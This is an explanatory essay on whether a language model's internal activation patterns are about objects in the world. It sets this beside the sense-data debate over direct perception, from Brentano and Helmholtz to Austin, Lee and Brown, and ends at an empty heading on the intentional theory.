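# Whether an AI system's internal states represent objects in the world, and the sense-data argument against direct perception

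## What it means for an internal state to be about something

Intentionality is the property of being about something. A belief that there is a dog at the gate has it, as do a sentence expressing that belief and a drawing of the dog, but a puddle does not. Philosophers and neural network researchers disagree about whether the internal states of artificial intelligence (AI) systems have it. An AI system's internal states vary with the signals it receives, such as text or the pixel values of an image, and these signals connect it only indirectly to objects in the world. A state inside the system might represent those objects, or it might only vary with them, as a shadow varies with whatever casts it. Philosophers raised a similar doubt about human perception long before computers existed, arguing that the senses also deliver only the effects of objects.

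Suppose researchers find a pattern of activity in a language model (the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) that occurs when the text concerns dogs and seldom otherwise. The pattern might be about words in the input, such as "dog", "puppy" or "spaniel". It might be about a regularity in language, namely that such words tend to appear near "leash", "bark" and "vet". Or it might be about dogs, the animals. A network that sorts photographs raises the same difficulty. Its dog pattern might stand for an arrangement of pixels in one picture, for a regularity across many pictures (a muzzle, floppy ears, a certain texture of fur), or for the animal photographed. In ordinary text and photographs, all of these occur together nearly all the time, so the pattern's correlation with dogs does not by itself show which one the pattern represents. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*,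 Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) list whether language models represent real-world entities, or only the syntax and distribution of words, as an open problem in their field.

### How a language model produces its internal states

A language model is an artificial neural network, made of layers of simple units joined by connections with numerical weights. Millière and Buckner (2026) describe how it works in *The Philosophy of Language Models*. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model replaces each token with a vector, a long list of numbers. At this stage the vector for "dog" is the same in every sentence. The vectors then pass through the layers in order. At each layer, a mechanism called attention adds information from other tokens to each token's vector, giving more weight to the tokens that matter more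 in the context. After a few layers, the vector at "dog" in "guide dog" therefore differs from the one in "hot dog". The values the units take during this process are called activations, and they are the usual candidates for the network's internal states.

The model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next, given all the tokens before it, written P(tokenᵢ | token₁, …, tokenᵢ₋₁). To produce text, the program selects a probable token, appends it to the input and runs the computation again.

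Activations last only while the model processes an input. Training changes the weights. In pretraining, an optimisation algorithm works through text and code, often trillions of words, and repeatedly adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that came next. Fine-tuning adjusts them further on smaller and more carefully chosen material. Developers use sample prompts with good responses, then answers that people have ranked for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The most advanced models go through a further stage that trains them to write out intermediate steps before answering.

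Millière and Buckner warn against concluding too quickly that the pattern can only concern words, as many people do because the machine never encounters a dog. Pretraining rewards the prediction of tokens, but it does not follow that predicting tokens is all the trained system does. They call this inference the redescription fallacy. Rejecting it does not establish that the pattern concerns dogs. Many current systems also take images, whose pixel values the network likewise converts into vectors, and many can use tools such as a search engine or a database, whose results arrive as more tokens. Such a system has more routes to the world than a model that has only a fixed body of text to draw on, although its input is still a signal.

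### Brentano and Chisholm on aboutness

Franz Brentano brought intentionality into modern philosophy in his *Psychology from an Empirical Standpoint* of 1874. He proposed that "direction toward an object" separates mental phenomena from physical ones. Someone who judges must affirm or deny something, and someone who loves must love something, but he thought nothing merely physical has this feature. The term goes back to the Latin *tendere*, and the image behind it is of a bow aimed at a target (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Intentionality*). It has no special link with intending to do something, since beliefs and fears have intentionality as much as intentions do.

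An internal state may be about something that does not exist, which makes it hard to treat aboutness as an ordinary relation. Chisholm (1957), in *Perceiving*, uses the example of Diogenes, the Greek philosopher who lived in a tub. Diogenes can look for an honest man even if there are no honest men, but he cannot sit in his tub unless there is a tub. Sitting in something is an ordinary relation, so both the sitter and the thing he sits in must exist. Looking for something has the same grammar, but apparently the thing sought need not exist.

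Brentano's students disagreed with both obvious accounts of what a thought's object is. If the object is in the thinker's mind, two people who think of Paris are thinking of different things, and neither is thinking of the city. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Franz Brentano* counts this as the most disastrous result for that reading. But if the object is the real thing, a thought about Hamlet or a golden mountain has no object. Brentano himself protested that he had never put the object inside the mind, since a man who promises to marry someone is promising to marry a real person, not a figment. He later described aboutness as only "quasi-relational", a term that does little to solve the problem.

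The dog pattern can't simply be about whichever dog caused it, because the same pattern would presumably occur in a text about Cerberus, the three-headed dog of Greek myth, which never existed and so caused nothing. Chisholm took such cases to show that aboutness cannot be a physical relation, because a physical relation can hold only between things that exist. One reply is that representations of things that don't exist are built from representations of things that do. For example, the representation of a unicorn combines those of a horse and a horn. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes this reply as promising for some concepts but says it faces well-known difficulties as a general strategy.

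Chisholm also turned Brentano's thesis into a claim about sentences, and in this form one can try it on machines. He gave three marks by which to recognise an intentional sentence:

- Neither the sentence nor its denial implies that the thing it mentions exists, as with "Diogenes looked for an honest man".
- Neither the sentence nor its denial implies that the clause inside it is true, as with "James believes there are tigers in India".
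- Putting one description of a thing in place of another can turn a truth into a falsehood. In 1944 most people knew that Eisenhower was in command. They did not know that the man who would succeed Truman was in command, though he was the same man.

The thesis is that we can describe everything merely physical without such sentences, but can describe believing, wanting or perceiving without them only by using special terms that physical description never needs. Chisholm gives the example of a cash register. Instead of saying that it "knows" that 7 and 5 are 12, we can say that if you press the keys marked 7 and 5, it produces a slip marked 12. A sceptic about language models holds, in effect, that we can likewise replace "this pattern represents dogs" with a list of the inputs that produce the pattern and the outputs that it makes more likely.

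Chisholm doubted that such a translation would work for signs in general. An earlier paper, *Intentionality and the Theory of Signs* (Chisholm, 1952), considers a bell that signals food to a dog. Chisholm rejected the definition on which the bell is a sign of food because it affects the dog as food would. If sharing some effects is enough, every stimulus is a sign of every other, and if the bell must have all the effects of food, the dog must try to eat the bell. He preferred a definition on which the bell puts the dog into a bodily state that leads to surprise if no food follows. He conceded that this might work for the dog without any intentional term, but he thought it failed for people. A man who hears that his aunt is at the railway station will not be surprised by her absence unless he goes there, looks for her, does not mistake someone else for her, and does not take the bus terminal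 for the station. Each repair to the definition brings back an intentional term such as "look for", "take" or "believe".

Brentano's marks of the mental may pick out something much more common than minds. A glass is fragile even if nothing ever breaks it, so fragility too seems directed at an event that may never happen. The philosopher U. T. Place argued that being directed at something that may not exist is a mark of dispositions in general. If he is right, finding this one feature in a neural network would be unsurprising and only weak evidence of anything mental.

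### Vehicle and content, original and derived, near and far

Some of the disagreement about machines comes from confusing a representation with what it represents. Williams and colleagues complain that researchers who study the inner workings of networks use "feature" both for a component of the model, such as a direction in the space of its activations, and for what that component stands for, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Philosophers call the component the "vehicle" and what it stands for the "content". Nobody disputes that the vehicle of the dog pattern is a set of numbers in a computer, but its content need not be numerical, just as a word written in ink need not be about ink.

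A second distinction concerns where content comes from. The written word "dog" means dogs because people use it to mean dogs. Chisholm, following the philosopher Moritz Schlick, held that a sentence has meaning only because its users give it one. Content that depends on users in this way is called derived. Derived content has to come from something that already has content, so most philosophers suppose that some states, above all human thoughts, have original content, which needs no interpreter. Daniel Dennett rejected any sharp line between the two, on the ground that original intentionality is itself a product of natural selection. Readers can give meaning to the text that a language model prints, but the model's activation pattern is a harder case because nobody looks at it in ordinary use. John Searle held that computers have only derived content. Sprevak and Fallon's *Intro to the Symposium*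 summarises a paper in which Raphaël Millière and Dimitri Coelho Mollo argue that the internal representations of language models have content of their own.

A third distinction is between the proximal signal and the distal object. The proximal signal is what reaches a system's input, such as light on a retina, pixel values or tokens. The distal object is the thing in the world that the signal comes from, in this case a dog.

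A state can have original content about distal objects without its owner understanding that content or being aware of it. On the usual account in neuroscience, neurons early in the visual system represent edges, though the animal neither understands those signals nor is aware of them. Most philosophical theories of content are meant to explain something that understanding presupposes, rather than understanding or consciousness itself. Most philosophers treat consciousness as a separate problem, so explaining aboutness would not by itself explain consciousness. Millière and Buckner also separate these questions for language models, discussing representation, belief and consciousness in turn. Someone can hold that the dog pattern represents dogs and deny that the model believes anything about them.

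### Why correlation is not enough

The number of rings in a tree trunk varies with the tree's age, smoke varies with fire, and the height of a column of mercury varies with temperature. The rings are said to carry information about the tree's age because observing them reduces uncertainty about it, and the same is true of smoke and fire, and of mercury and temperature. Machine-learning researchers often call an activation pattern a representation just because it carries information in this sense, as Millière and Buckner observe. Philosophers and cognitive scientists generally require more. Sprevak and Fallon report a marked lack of agreement across neuroscience, psychology and AI on what "representation" means.

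For an internal state to be about something, it must also be possible for the state to be wrong. A summer drought can leave a tree with two rings for one year. A forester who counts them will get the age wrong, but the rings aren't mistaken, because they were never supposed to be a tally. By contrast, if a person shouts "fire" when nothing is burning, what they shout is false.

An example from Chisholm shows how hard it is to explain error in terms of correlation. Karl, who speaks German, sees a fox, takes it for a dog, and is willing to call it "Hund". Suppose we define the meaning of "Hund" for Karl as whatever he is willing to apply the word to. Then "Hund" means dogs or foxes that look like dogs, and Karl has made no mistake. Counting only the things he usually applies the word to does not help either. If the only thing he has ever called "Einhorn" is a horse he mistook for a unicorn,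 his word for unicorn would be true of that horse.

Suppose Karl mistakenly writes in a letter that there was a dog at his fence last night, and the dog pattern occurs in a language model processing the letter. If the pattern is about the words in the input, it is correct, because the word "dog" is there. If it is about a regularity in language, it is also correct, because "leash" and "bark" are likely to turn up in such a passage. It is in error only if it is about dogs and the model is using it to represent what was at the fence. The first two possibilities can be distinguished if the pattern also occurs for a passage about an animal that barks, fetches a stick and goes to the vet, with no word for a dog anywhere in it. A state whose content was "a dog-word has occurred" would be in error there, but a state that tracked the regularity would not. The three candidates therefore differ in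 when they make the model's internal state mistaken.

A verdict of error in this case also assumes that the representation has a particular target, meaning the thing it is being applied to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on teleological theories describes someone who glimpses crumpled paper blowing down a street and sees it as a cat. The representation is a state of the brain, its content is cat, and its target is the paper. It is a misrepresentation because the content doesn't match the target. The person can see the paper, which makes it fairly clear what the target is. The model has only Karl's sentence, so someone who says it is wrong about the fox needs some account of how the fox came to be its target.

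A theory of content has to distinguish a representation from a mere correlate, allow for error, and say which link in a causal chain an internal state represents. The last may be the hardest. When a person sees a dog, light reflected from the dog strikes the retina, the retina sends signals down the optic nerve, and a brain state results. When a language model processes a report of the dog, the chain runs from the dog to someone's experience of it, then to a sentence, tokens, vectors, and finally an internal pattern. The pattern correlates with every link, usually most closely with the nearest ones, which is a standing objection to any theory that defines content by information alone. Anyone who holds that the pattern represents dogs must explain why it doesn't instead represent the tokens, the sentence or the writer's state of mind, all of which are closer to it in the chain.

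## The case that the senses give only signs of their causes

A chain of causes runs from a dog to the brain state of someone who sees it. Many scientists and philosophers have concluded from this that nobody is ever immediately aware of the dog, but only of something at the perceiver's end of the chain. The usual form of this view is indirect realism, which holds that we are aware of external objects only by being aware of something inner that they cause. It is still a form of realism because it accepts that dogs exist and that we can know a good deal about them. German physiologists argued for it in the nineteenth century using experiments on the senses, and British philosophers in the twentieth century used illusions and hallucinations to argue for a similar view.

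### Müller on the nerves

In his textbook *Handbuch der Physiologie des Menschen* (1833–40), the influential physiologist Johannes Müller set out ten laws of sensation, which historians call the doctrine of specific nerve energies. *Realism without Tears I* (Isaac 2019) examines the evidence for each law. Much of it comes from cases where the same cause produces different sensations in different senses, or where different causes produce the same sensation.

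One cause can produce different sensations. If wires from an early battery touch someone's eye, the person sees a flash. The same wires produce ringing in the ear and a taste on the tongue. A tuning fork produces a note in the ear but only a tickle on the skin. Different causes can also produce the same kind of sensation. We see colours when light enters the eye, but also when something presses on it, when the blood vessels of the retina are inflamed, or when there is a narcotic in the blood.

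Müller inferred that the kind of sensation depends on which nerve is active, whatever excites it. He did not know whether this was due to the nerve itself or to the place in the brain where it ends, although his evidence favoured the brain. One patient who had lost an eye still had visions, and people who have lost a limb may feel pain in the missing limb.

The psychologist J. W. Bridges objected in 1912 that the sensations in these experiments are not of the same kind. The taste of a battery is not much like the taste of food, and Bridges thought people can always tell the difference. Isaac replies that they sometimes can't, as when someone mistakes a ringing in the ears for a hum in the room. We also use the same words for both, calling a patch of colour "purple" whether it comes from light or from pressure on the eye. Still, this half of the evidence is weaker, because it is easier to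 tell that two causes are the same than that two sensations are of the same kind.

Müller's most famous conclusion was that what reaches consciousness in sensation is a condition of the nerve, not a quality of the external body. This goes further than the experiments, which show only that the nerve strongly affects what a sensation is like. A telephone strongly affects how a voice sounds, but it does not follow that we hear only the telephone. Müller was not a sceptic, however. He thought that we can learn how external things behave by abstracting general principles from patterns in our sensations, much as Newton found the law of gravity without knowing what gravity was.

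### Helmholtz on signs and images

In *The Facts in Perception*, an 1878 lecture in Berlin, Hermann von Helmholtz turned Müller's findings into a general theory of what we can learn from the senses. He had studied medicine under Müller, and he added examples of his own. For instance, the same vibrations cause a sensation of light in the eye and of heat in the skin. These sensations are so different that physicists needed laborious experiments before they accepted that light and radiant heat were the same sort of thing.

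Helmholtz's best example is white light. Red and greenish blue light together look white, but so do yellow and ultramarine, or greenish yellow and violet, and the eye cannot tell these mixtures apart. If the ear worked the same way, the chord of C and F would sound like the chord of D and G. Helmholtz added that physicists had found no regular similarity between lights that look alike, apart from their effect on the eye.

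Helmholtz concluded that a sensation is a sign of its cause, not an image of it. An image must resemble its object in some way, as a statue has the same shape as the person and a painting has the same colours as well. A sign need not resemble what it stands for, as long as like objects, acting in like circumstances, produce like signs.

We can write this requirement as a function, s = f(x, c), where x is the object acting on the sense organ, c is the circumstances (including the state of the nerves) and s is the resulting sensation, which serves as a sign of x. If two sensations differ in the same circumstances, different objects must have caused them. But different objects may also produce the same sensation, as the mixtures that look white do.

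Helmholtz thought this was enough for science. A law of nature connects like conditions with like consequences, so if like things produce like signs, a regular sequence in the world will produce a regular sequence of sensations. Suppose a certain kind of berry develops red pigment and sugar together as it ripens. Then anyone who eats these berries will find a red colour and a sweet taste together. Neither sensation resembles its cause, but the connection between the sensations matches the connection between the pigment and the sugar. In Helmholtz's terms, sensations can give us an image of the laws that things obey, though they are not images of the things themselves.

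The match is imperfect wherever different causes share a sign. If a sour berry looks exactly as red as the sweet one, the person will find that red things are only sometimes sweet, even though the law connecting pigment and sugar in the sweet kind has no exceptions. To find that law, they need another sign that differs between the two plants, such as leaf shape.

### How unconscious inference leads to objects

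Sensations come to us as signs, but we seem to see berries and not signs of berries. Helmholtz explained this by what he called unconscious inference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hermann von Helmholtz* quotes an example he gave in 1868. If you touch a table with two fingers and feel a grain of sand under each, you suppose there are two grains. If you put the two fingers together with one grain between them, the same two nerves may carry the same sensations, but you suppose there is only one grain. You reach different conclusions because you are aware of where your fingers are.

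The process has the form of an ordinary inference from two premises:

1. Earlier experience has left a rule, for instance that when two fingers are pressed together and both feel something small and hard, there is one thing between them.
2. The present sensations are of that sort.
3. Therefore there is one thing between the fingers.

The inference is unconscious because we have forgotten the experiences behind the rule, and may never have put them into words. Helmholtz compared it with understanding one's mother tongue. Children learn what words mean from examples of their use, and as adults they understand a sentence at once without remembering the examples. By 1878 he had stopped using the name "unconscious inference" because Schopenhauer and his followers used it for an idea he found unclear. He still believed the process underlies everything we call thought.

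Such an inference can be wrong even when the sensation is normal. Müller had noticed that we locate a touch at the skin, wherever along the nerve the excitation begins, because such excitations usually begin at the skin. Someone who has lost a hand may therefore feel pain in the hand. The pain is real and has a cause, but the person locates it, out of habit, in a hand that is no longer there.

To explain how anyone could learn the first of these rules from sensations alone, Helmholtz imagined a person with no experience, surrounded by objects at rest. As long as this person does nothing, their sensations stay the same. When they give an impulse to move their eyes or hands, the sensations change, and when they reverse the impulse, the earlier sensations return. They learn that they can have any sensation in a certain range whenever they choose, and they infer that what they would find was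 there all along. Later, the same movements produce a different range, and no impulse brings back the old one. So the person can make and undo some changes, while others happen regardless of what they want. Helmholtz thought that we first encounter a world other than ourselves through this difference.

Helmholtz's lifelong opponent Ewald Hering held instead that the ability to see a single scene in depth is inborn and that perception gives us direct access to real objects. These claims are separate, because an inborn ability might still work by interpreting signs, and a learned one might make us directly aware of objects. Evidence about what infants can do would therefore not settle whether sensations are signs.

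### The sense-data arguments

Helmholtz's case depends on a good deal of physiology, which scientists had to learn by using their senses. In the early twentieth century, philosophers at Cambridge and Oxford tried to start instead from what is present in experience, whatever its causes. They called this a sense-datum, meaning what is given to sense. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sense Data* (2021), they mainly agreed that we are immediately aware of sense-data, that each of us has our own, that sense-data have the properties they appear to have, and that we can be certain of those properties. If you look at a daisy with a mug in front of part of its stem, your sense-data include two green patches, one on each side of the mug, and you can't tell from them alone that the patches belong to one plant.

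The argument from illusion often begins with a straight stick standing half in water:

1. The stick looks bent.
2. If something looks bent to you, then you are aware of something that is bent.
3. The stick is not bent.
4. So what you are immediately aware of is not the stick. Call it a sense-datum.
5. Seeing a stick in water is so like seeing one in air that the immediate objects must be of the same sort.
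6. So when you see a stick in air, you are also immediately aware of a sense-datum.

The argument depends on the premise that if something appears to have a quality, there is something that has it. Philosophers now call this the Phenomenal Principle. Without it, we could say that the stick just looks different from how it is. The principle is false for some qualities, since a man can look rich without anybody being aware of something rich, so its defenders have to restrict it to qualities such as colour and shape. The Cambridge philosopher C. D. Broad defended it in those cases by asking why a round penny seen from the side should look elliptical, and not some other shape, if nothing elliptical is before your mind.

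Chisholm accused sense-datum theorists of the fallacy of inferring "is elliptical" from "appears elliptical" without argument. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the charge is not quite fair. The theorists made this inference because they already believed that every sensation consists of an act of awareness and its object, and that the object is just as it appears. Even so, they gave anyone who rejects that analysis little reason to accept the principle. Broad's question needs an answer, but an explanation of why the penny looks elliptical might mention only the round penny, the viewer's position and how vision works.

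The step from the stick in water to the stick in air needs its own argument. In *Perception* (1932), H. H. Price appealed to continuity, roughly as follows. A football looks like a flat disc from far away and gradually comes to bulge as you walk towards it. Your experience never changes abruptly during the walk, as one might expect it to if you went from being aware of a sense-datum to being aware of the ball. So Price thought that you are aware of a sense-datum the whole way. J. L. Austin, for one, denied that similar experiences must have similar objects.

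The argument from hallucination does not depend on there being anything bent or elliptical. Andrew Lee, in *A Theory of Sense-Data*, a recent defence of the theory, gives a version that comes to this:

1. Anyone who has a perceptual experience is presented with some particular thing that exists.
2. For any perception, there could be a hallucination that feels exactly the same.
3. In that hallucination, no external object is presented.
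4. If two experiences feel the same, then they are of the same basic kind, and present things of the same kind.
5. So in perception, too, we are presented with something other than external objects.

The argument from hallucination is better than the one from illusion because it assumes only that a hallucination presents something, not that this thing has the colour or shape that appears. Its main critics are intentionalists, who deny that experience always presents a particular thing that exists, and disjunctivists, who deny that hallucination and perception are the same basic kind of experience.

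The causal chain gives a reason to believe that a matching hallucination is possible. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sense-Data* describes how the reasoning goes when we think about somebody else's perception from outside:

1. When someone sees an apple, the apple starts a chain of events that ends in a brain state and an experience.
2. A drug could produce the same sort of brain state, and so the same sort of experience, with no apple there.
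3. In that case the person is immediately aware of something other than an apple.
4. What someone is immediately aware of depends only on the end of the chain.
5. So the person who sees an apple is also immediately aware of something other than the apple.

The fact that an apple causes an experience does not show that the experience is of something other than the apple. That follows only if we also assume that the last step in the causal chain determines what we are aware of. A direct realist, who thinks that we are aware of external objects without first being aware of anything else, will reject that assumption.

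The time lag provides a separate argument, which the philosopher Howard Robinson has defended:

1. Light from a distant star may take thousands of years to reach us, and the star may no longer exist when we see it.
2. We can be immediately aware only of what exists at the time.
3. So if the star has gone, we are immediately aware of something else.
4. Light and nerve signals always take some time, so the same is true of everything we see.

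The last step is weak. A table across the room still exists when its light reaches you, so the delay shows at most that you see the table as it was a fraction of a second ago. Even for the star, someone who denies that awareness has to be simultaneous with its object can say that we see the star itself, as it was when the light left it.

### What Moore, Russell, Price and Ayer held

G. E. Moore introduced the term "sense-data" in a paper of 1909. He thought it obvious that they existed, and that the only question was what they were. He distinguished sharply between an act of sensing, which is mental, and its object, which need not be, and he spent half a century trying out different accounts of how sense-data relate to physical things. On one account, a sense-datum is part of the surface of an object, so we are directly aware of the top of a penny, for example. A penny seen at an angle is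 a problem for this account, because its surface is round and Moore thought that it looked elliptical. To keep the account, he had to allow that a sense-datum can seem different from how it is. In his last publication on the subject, in 1957, he preferred the view that sense-data represent physical objects.

Bertrand Russell began *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912) by asking whether any knowledge is beyond reasonable doubt, and gave our knowledge of sense-data as his first example. He argued that the shape we see changes as we walk round a table, but the real table does not, so what we see is not the real table. He held that the table is a material object that causes our sense-data and best explains them. He did not think that sense-data were mental. Two years later he dropped the inference to material objects and treated a table as a logical construction out of sense-data and "sensibilia",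 the appearances that the table would present from places where nobody is looking. He later argued that we know only the structure of the causes of our experience.

Price asked his readers to consider a tomato in good light. He argued that we can doubt that it is a tomato, or that any physical object is there at all, but not that there is a red, round, somewhat bulging patch. He thought that sense-data such as this patch might depend on minds for their existence, but were neither mental nor parts of physical things. On his account, we put together sense-data from many points of view into the shape of a solid, and accept without inference that something with causal powers occupies that place.

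A. J. Ayer argued in *The Foundations of Empirical Knowledge* (1940) that the dispute over direct perception was about which way of talking to adopt, not about any fact. One person says that a penny stays round and looks elliptical, while another says that it becomes elliptical when we move. Ayer thought that no observation could decide between them. He recommended talking about sense-data, so that a statement about a penny becomes a statement about the sense-data that people have, or would have in other circumstances.

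### Three conclusions that need separate arguments

Writers on perception often conflate three conclusions: that the immediate object of awareness is inner, that we know about external objects only by inference, and that we can think only about what is inner. A person can hold any one of these without the others.

If the arguments from illusion and hallucination succeed, they show that we are immediately aware of something other than the stick or the apple, but not yet that this something is inner. The nineteenth-century philosopher William Hamilton thought that in vision we are immediately aware of the image on the retina, which is physical, and Moore, Russell and Price all denied that sense-data were mental. The hallucination argument comes closest to showing that they are inner, because it is hard to say what else could be present to someone in an empty room. Frank Jackson added an argument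 from colour in *Perception* (1977). He held that we see an object by seeing patches of colour, that the only properties in the external world that affect our eyes and brains are ones science recognises, and that colour is not one of them. He concluded that the patches are mental. His argument depends on a disputed view of colour, since one can also treat colour as a surface's power to produce a certain experience.

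None of these arguments shows that we infer the existence of objects. Broad accepted that we are immediately aware of something distinct from physical objects, but he thought it simply makes us believe in them, and that no inference could produce or justify this belief. The main argument that knowledge of objects is inferred appeals to certainty. If we can be certain of sense-data but not of tables, our beliefs about tables seem to need support from our beliefs about sense-data. Helmholtz had evidence for a different kind of inference. The grain of sand example suggests that the brain uses one piece of information to interpret another, which is a claim about how beliefs arise, not about what would justify them.

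None of the arguments supports the conclusion that we can think only about what is inner, which is the conclusion that bears most on intentionality. The arguments concern what we are immediately aware of, and we can think about things we are not immediately aware of, such as Julius Caesar. Reaching the conclusion would also require a theory of meaning. Some empiricists held such a theory, on which every word either stands for a property of sense-data or is defined in terms of words that do. Ayer's translation of talk about pennies into talk about sense-data belongs with that theory. Russell, in 1912, accepted sense-data but avoided the conclusion. He thought that we can refer to the table as the physical object that causes certain sense-data, and so think about it without being acquainted with it.

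Lee makes a similar argument using the example of a portrait. Suppose that someone in a hall of presidential portraits asks which American president was oldest at his inauguration, and you point to the portrait of Joe Biden and say "That guy". You mean the man, not the canvas, even if you have never met him. Helmholtz's theory that sensations are signs of external causes also requires that we can think about more than our sensations, because otherwise nobody could state the theory.

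### Where sense-data are, and how many speckles they have

The sense-datum theory was among the least popular views in a 2020 survey of philosophers. One common objection is that there is nowhere for sense-data to be. Suppose someone in a grey room hallucinates a red tomato. By the Phenomenal Principle, they are aware of something red. Nothing in the room is red, and the only red things in their head are things like blood, which is not what they seem to see. Some theorists reply that sense-data exist in a private mental space, but then it is unclear how that space relates to the one containing the room.

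The case of the speckled hen raises a difficulty about what sense-data are like. Gilbert Ryle put it to Ayer in discussion, and Chisholm published a paper on it in 1942. If you glance at a speckled hen, it looks to have a lot of speckles, but no particular number. If your sense-datum has exactly 48, it has a property you are unaware of, so it is harder to be certain about sense-data than it seemed. If it has many speckles but no definite number, it is unlike anything else we know to exist. Ayer was willing to accept the second possibility, but most philosophers have found it hard to believe.

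Lee answers both objections by giving up several claims usually associated with the theory. On Lee's account, a sense-datum is a neural state as its owner experiences it, so it is in the head. It can have a place in the visual field too, just as a chess piece has a place both on the board and in the room. Lee also rejects the Phenomenal Principle. A hallucinated tomato requires something "red★" rather than something red. Red★ is Lee's term for the quality an experience has when something looks red to us. Surgeons looking into the person's brain would no more expect to see the redness★ than to see a pain.

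Lee answers the problem of indeterminacy by distinguishing a representation's vehicle from its content. An impressionist painting may leave it indefinite how many people are in a crowd, even though the paint itself is definite. Similarly, a glance at the hen could produce a fully definite neural state whose content is only that there are many speckles. That state will have properties that the perceiver doesn't notice. Lee accepts this, since the claim that sense-data have every property they appear to have allows them to have other properties too.

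These answers work partly because Lee claims less than earlier sense-datum theorists did. Lee holds that we perceive by means of sense-data but do not perceive the sense-data themselves. When you look at a tomato, the tomato is the direct object of your perception. Some will doubt that this is still a sense-datum theory, and Lee spends several pages arguing that it is. The theory also still needs an account of how redness★ relates to the brain. Lee mentions several, each borrowed from existing theories of consciousness, but nothing in the theory determines which is right.

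### Whether signs might be signs of nothing

In *Materialism and Empirio-criticism* (1909), Vladimir Lenin argued against Helmholtz that signs can stand for imaginary things, so if sensations are only signs, we have no assurance that the objects they stand for exist. Lenin held that sensations are instead images or copies of objects. Helmholtz had partly invited Lenin's objection by comparing sensations with written names, since some names are for things that don't exist.

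Even if sensations were copies of objects, the resemblance would not show that the objects exist. A painter can produce a detailed picture of a three-headed dog without there being one. A photograph is evidence that a dog was in front of the camera because the dog caused the photograph. Helmholtz thought that sensations also have causes, and insisted that they are "precisely signs of something". In this respect a sensation is more like smoke than like a name, because smoke always has a source.

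This answers Lenin only in part. Every sensation has a cause, but Müller had shown that the cause may lie inside the body, as with the flashes that come from an inflamed retina. To find out whether anything exists outside the body, we have to look at how sensations go together, especially which changes we can undo by moving. Even a perfectly regular pattern does not prove that physical objects exist, since God could be the cause of the whole order of our sensations, as George Berkeley held. Lee doubts that anyone can prove the sceptic wrong, but thinks that an external world may still be the best explanation of the patterns in our experience. We might learn about that world indirectly, as viewers learn about a documentary's subject from a screen.

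A sensation of red has several causes, including the berry, the light the berry reflects and the excited nerve, and it is still unclear which of them the sensation is a sign of. Helmholtz's account of movement suggests a reason for choosing the berry. When you turn your head, the pattern of light on your retina changes and so does the activity in your optic nerve, but the berry stays where it is. A rule that predicts what you will see next, whichever way you turn, is much simpler if it is about the berry. Neither Helmholtz's theory nor Lee's settles whether this makes the sensation about the berry or only makes it useful to treat it that way. Lee expressly leaves open what gives a sense-datum its content.

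## The case that perception reaches objects directly

A direct realist can accept everything Müller and Helmholtz discovered about the nerves, because direct realism is a claim about what we are aware of and is compatible with a long, complicated process between the object and the perceiver. But a direct realist must reject at least one premise in each argument for sense-data, and explain what happens in illusions and hallucinations if nobody is aware of a sense-datum. Philosophers have disagreed about which premise to reject. In psychology, J. J. Gibson defended the further claim that perception needs no inference. His critics replied that he had not explained how an animal perceives its surroundings from the light it receives.

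### Austin on looks and on the word "directly"

J. L. Austin's *Sense and Sensibilia*, lectures published in 1962 after his death, is largely an attack on Ayer. Austin rejected the Phenomenal Principle. A straight stick looks bent in water because water refracts light, and he saw nothing puzzling in that. In another of his examples, people looking at a church camouflaged as a barn see a church that looks like a barn. Austin saw no need to add a second, barn-like object that exists only for the viewer.

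He also rejected the premise that experiences that are alike must have objects of the same sort. The stick in water does not look exactly like a bent stick in air, partly because we can see the water. Even when two things do look exactly alike, they may be of different sorts, such as a lemon and a piece of soap.

Austin also objected to how philosophers use the word "directly". Someone sees a procession indirectly if they watch it through a periscope instead of from the kerb. "Directly" gets its meaning from a contrast with a particular way of seeing indirectly, which varies from case to case. Austin thought that philosophers who say we directly perceive only sense-data have dropped these ordinary contrasts without supplying another.

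Hallucination is harder for Austin to explain than illusion, because there is no object there to look like anything. He insisted that illusions and delusions are different, and that a drinker who sees pink rats has something seriously wrong with him. Such a case gives us no reason to change our description of what happens when a healthy person sees a stick. Even if he is right, this doesn't explain the drinker's experience.

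One proposal is that the drinker is sensing in a certain manner rather than being aware of an object. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Objects of Perception* compares the sentence "David Beckham has a beautiful free kick", which means that he takes free kicks beautifully, not that he owns a kick. Similarly, a person who seems to see something yellow senses "yellowly". Chisholm held a version of this adverbial theory. Frank Jackson objected that it gives the same description of different experiences. Someone who sees a brown square beside a green triangle senses brownly, squarely, greenly and triangularly, and so does someone who sees a green square beside a brown triangle. Adverbialists can invent a more complicated adverb for each case ("brown-squarely"), but then they have to explain what sensing brown-squarely has in common with sensing brownly.

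### Seeing an object by means of something else

We can give "directly" a fixed sense, whatever Austin thought of its existing uses. Brown (2025), in *From immediate perception to perceptual belief*, adopts a definition on which we perceive a thing mediately if we perceive it by virtue of perceiving something else, and immediately otherwise. When you watch a football match on television, for example, you perceive the match mediately, because you see it by seeing the screen. You can also turn your attention to the screen and notice a scratch on it.

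Light, the retinal image and nerve signals all come between a cup and someone who sees it, but the person doesn't see any of them in the way a viewer sees a television screen. You do not attend to your own retinal image and work out from it that there is a cup. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts the distinction, these are intermediaries in the process of perception but not things we perceive on the way. Similarly, the lenses in a pair of spectacles are part of how you see the cup, though you may be unaware of them until one gets smeared.

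A causal chain between an object and a perceiver does not by itself make the perceiver's awareness of the object indirect. A sense-datum theorist can still argue on other grounds, such as hallucination, that we are directly aware of sense-data produced at the end of that chain rather than of the object.

On Brown's definition, perception can also be indirect without involving anything inner. When someone faces you, for example, you see their front but not their back. José Luis Bermúdez argued in 2000, as Moore had once suggested, that we immediately perceive only the facing surface of an object, and see the whole object by seeing that surface. He thought this explained how we can look at a bottle, say "That is a bottle", and refer directly to it, which he thought traditional sense-data could not explain. Brown disagrees, and defends a veil of perception that still allows us to refer directly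 to physical objects. If Brown is right, the fact that our thoughts refer directly to the bottle is not evidence that we perceive it directly.

### The intentional theory

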